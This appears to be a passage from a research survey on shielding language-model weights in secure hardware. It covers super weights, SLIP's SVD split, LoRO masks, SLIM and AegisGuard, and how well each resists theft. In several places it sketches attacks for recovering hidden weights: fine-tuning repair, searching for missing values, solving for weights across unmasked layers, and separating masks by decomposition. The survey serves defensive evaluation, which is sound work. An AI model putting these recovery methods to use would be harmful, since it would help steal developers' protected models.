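One result suggests that a thief might fail to learn missing super weights by ordinary training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance on a four-choice test. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once. But these experiments adapted an intact model to a new task, so they didn't test recovery. A thief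 can also search for the values without training, or train other weights to compensate.

No published experiment appears to put super weights in secure hardware and then let an attacker try to restore them. The nearest is an informal forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, which describes deleting one super weight from OLMo-1B and repairing the model on a laptop without a GPU. The repair froze the damaged model and trained a correction to the one row of weights that had contained the super weight. It took 400 steps with two examples each:

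| | Perplexity | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 17.4 | 2.86 |
| Super weight removed | 2,884.3 | 7.97 |
| After the repair | 25.2 | 3.23 |

The repair undid 92.7% of the rise in loss. It spread the correction over many weights in the row rather than just restoring the missing value, and keeping only the 16 largest corrections made the result much worse. As with image classifiers, a thief can restore a missing weight's function without recovering its value.

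The repair trained the damaged model to match the intact model's full probabilities for every next word, which a thief would not have. It also left in place OLMo-1B's other known super weight, which is in the same row. However, a thief could first try a simple search for the missing value, and the post reports no test of this.

Hiding far more weights makes recovery harder. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) withholds 1.05 billion weights of Mistral-7B, about 15% of the model. Attackers who filled the gap with random values and fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets ended up with much lower accuracy than the original. Removing Mistral-7B's one super weight also makes the model useless, but that loss is much easier to recover from. The test did not include the easiest attack, which is to fill the gap with weights from a related public model.

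### SLIP: hiding patterns instead of entries

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, propose a way to hide something harder to replace than a few entries. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

```
W = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃·u₃v₃ᵀ + ...      σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ ...
```

Each u and v is a list of numbers, each product uvᵀ is a pattern covering the whole matrix, and σ is its strength. SLIP keeps the k strongest patterns on the secure side, which can be a TEE or a cloud server, and exposes the sum of the rest. A matrix with two patterns, of strengths 4 and 2, splits like this:

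```
true weights       secure side       exposed
[ 3  1 ]     =     [ 2  2 ]     +    [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]           [ 2  2 ]          [ -1   1 ]
```

Every exposed entry is wrong, yet the secure hardware stores little. For a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, a size used in Llama-7B, ten patterns take 151,040 numbers, compared with 45 million for the whole matrix. The hardware also doesn't have to store a list of positions.

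Refael and colleagues chose where to split the model by measuring how much removing parts of it hurt performance. In Llama-2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, removing fewer than ten patterns from one kind of matrix in a single block of layers could raise perplexity from about 10 to thousands. When they skipped whole blocks, the early ones mattered most. Both tests measure fragility, so they share the weakness of the super-weight argument.

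Refael and colleagues tested recovery on Phi-2 after splitting the model in five different ways. In every case, the exposed part performed no better than chance. They then fine-tuned each exposed part for ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The versions that exposed between 92% and 97.5% of the model stayed broken, but recovery became easier as the exposed share grew. The initial damage was therefore a poor predictor of how well a split would resist repair.

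The secure side had to hold at least 2.5% of the model in the splits that resisted recovery. For Phi-2, that is about 68 million of its 2.7 billion weights, or 135 MB at 2 bytes each. A cloud server can easily hold that, but it is slightly more than the 128 MB that Xiong and colleagues allow for a TEE.

SLIP assumes that the attacker controls the device, knows the architecture and the method, and can query the model freely. The recovery test used a weaker attack, LoRA fine-tuning on a small public dataset, with no related public model to supply the missing patterns. If the protected model were fine-tuned from a public one, its strongest patterns would probably be close to the public model's, and a thief could copy them from there.

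The exposed part also reveals something about the hidden part. Refael and colleagues rule out k = 1, because an attacker could calculate a single hidden pattern from a few queries. The small example suggests why. The exposed matrix turns the input [1, 1] into zero, and patterns in this decomposition are always at right angles to each other, so the hidden part must be some multiple of

```
[ 1  1 ]
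[ 1  1 ]
```

The attacker again has to search for only one number, the multiple 2. The same geometry helps him when k is larger. Ten hidden patterns in a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 take 81,920 numbers to store, but an attacker who can read the rest precisely has only 10 × 10 = 100 unknowns. Rounding the exposed weights would obscure this geometry, and in a matrix that is far from square the attacker has many more unknowns. No published attack appears to use the geometry, but one that did would test the shielding better than general fine-tuning does.

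SLIP masks the data it sends to the exposed side with one-time pads, much like the Magnitude scheme. Refael and colleagues prove that this protocol leaks nothing useful if the split is "safe", meaning the exposed weights give an attacker no advantage over querying the model. They hypothesize that a safe split exists. A companion paper, *SLIP-SEC* (2025), gives formal definitions and covers attackers who break the protocol's rules, but a proof about the protocol can't show that a particular split is safe.

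The published procedure also fails to protect a split layer when neither neighboring layer is split. The secure side sends the layer's output unmasked because the next layer isn't split, and the attacker knows its input because the previous layer isn't split either. He can then solve for the hidden weights as he could with an unmasked layer in an image classifier. To prevent this, a developer would have to split layers in long runs or keep more of the network on the secure side.

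The speed estimate comes from a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 with only feed-forward layers, a third of them split between a device and a cloud server. The cloud did 1.5% of the operations. Computation on the device took 150 milliseconds and data transfer took 71, so the user would wait much longer for the network than for the secure computation, which took under a millisecond.

### What newer systems shield

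Recent systems for large models have mostly given up ranking the original weights:

| System | What the TEE keeps | How the developer chooses it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisGuard (2025) | Some of the LoRA adapters | By each adapter's measured effect on theft | Thief's copy about 39% accurate, as with every adapter shielded |
| LoRO (2025) | Small factors that cancel a mask | No ranking: the mask covers every layer | Theft at 0.94 times the black-box baseline |
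| SLIM (2026) | The key to a mixing of the weights | No ranking: it mixes runs of consecutive layers | Up to 13.80 times faster than earlier obfuscation |

Only AegisGuard still selects which parts of the model to shield. Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to rank the adapters by their estimated gain to a thief. This measure is much closer to the difficulty of recovery than fragility is. Shielding only the most sensitive adapters made responses two to three times as fast as with earlier methods, mainly because less data has to enter the TEE.

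LoRO adds a mask to every weight matrix. A mask of independent random numbers would take as much computation to remove as the layer itself, so Xiong and colleagues build it from two thin matrices, A and B:

```
exposed weights    W' = W + A·B
GPU computes       W'·x
TEE subtracts      A·(B·x)
```

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 mask, the subtraction takes 65,536 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Reusing the same factors across layers cuts secure memory use from gigabytes to megabytes. LoRO took 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected model. It reduced model stealing to 0.94 times the black-box baseline, compared with 3.37 times under existing schemes. A result below 1 probably reflects chance or a weak attack.

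The thin matrices could also be a weakness. A thief with the public model can subtract its weights from the exposed ones, leaving the mask plus the small changes from fine-tuning. If the mask is much larger than those changes, a singular value decomposition might separate the two. ArrowCloak failed because its mask left a simple pattern of this kind, so LoRO needs to be tested against an attacker who looks for one.

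SLIM is designed to reduce the number of exchanges with the TEE. Wang and colleagues mix groups of weight vectors using Householder matrices, which act as reflections, then shuffle them. The mixed data can pass through several layers before the TEE has to restore them. SLIM's speed-up is relative to other obfuscation schemes, so it doesn't show how much slower SLIM is than an unprotected model.

SLIM mixes the vectors because shuffling and rescaling alone leave them open to the direction-matching attack described earlier. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues tried that attack against five schemes that use light obfuscation, on four transformers including BERT and GPT-2. The resulting copies were 1.67 times as accurate as a black-box copy, almost the same as the 1.70 times measured with no protection.

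### How far the image results apply

SLIP's recovery test, the attack in *Game of Arrows* and the results on super weights all come from transformers, though *Game of Arrows* also included an image model. BERT and GPT-2 are small by current standards. TEESlice, whose exposed weights are all public, also passed a stealing test on BART, another small language model. There appears to be no such test on a language model for the Magnitude scheme, NNSplitter or TensorShield. DistShield is claimed to scale to language models, but that claim is not a test of those three schemes. The finding that a thief can repair the loss of the largest 1% of weights comes from image classifiers.

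The approach probably carries over, because fine-tuned language models also stay close to their public versions. A thief may gain less, however, because a public language model can already do much of what a fine-tuned one does. Unprotected image classifiers gave a thief 4.57 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 1.70 times for language models in *Game of Arrows*, though the tasks differ.

A thief also has more data to train on when copying a language model. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each token can carry up to 15 bits, so a 200-token answer could carry 3,000 bits, nearly as much as 500 CIFAR-100 labels. Real text carries less because it is predictable, but the thief can also train on any book or web page, since learning to predict the next word requires no separate labels. A scheme that relies on a shortage of labelled data would therefore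 probably protect a language model less well than an image classifier.
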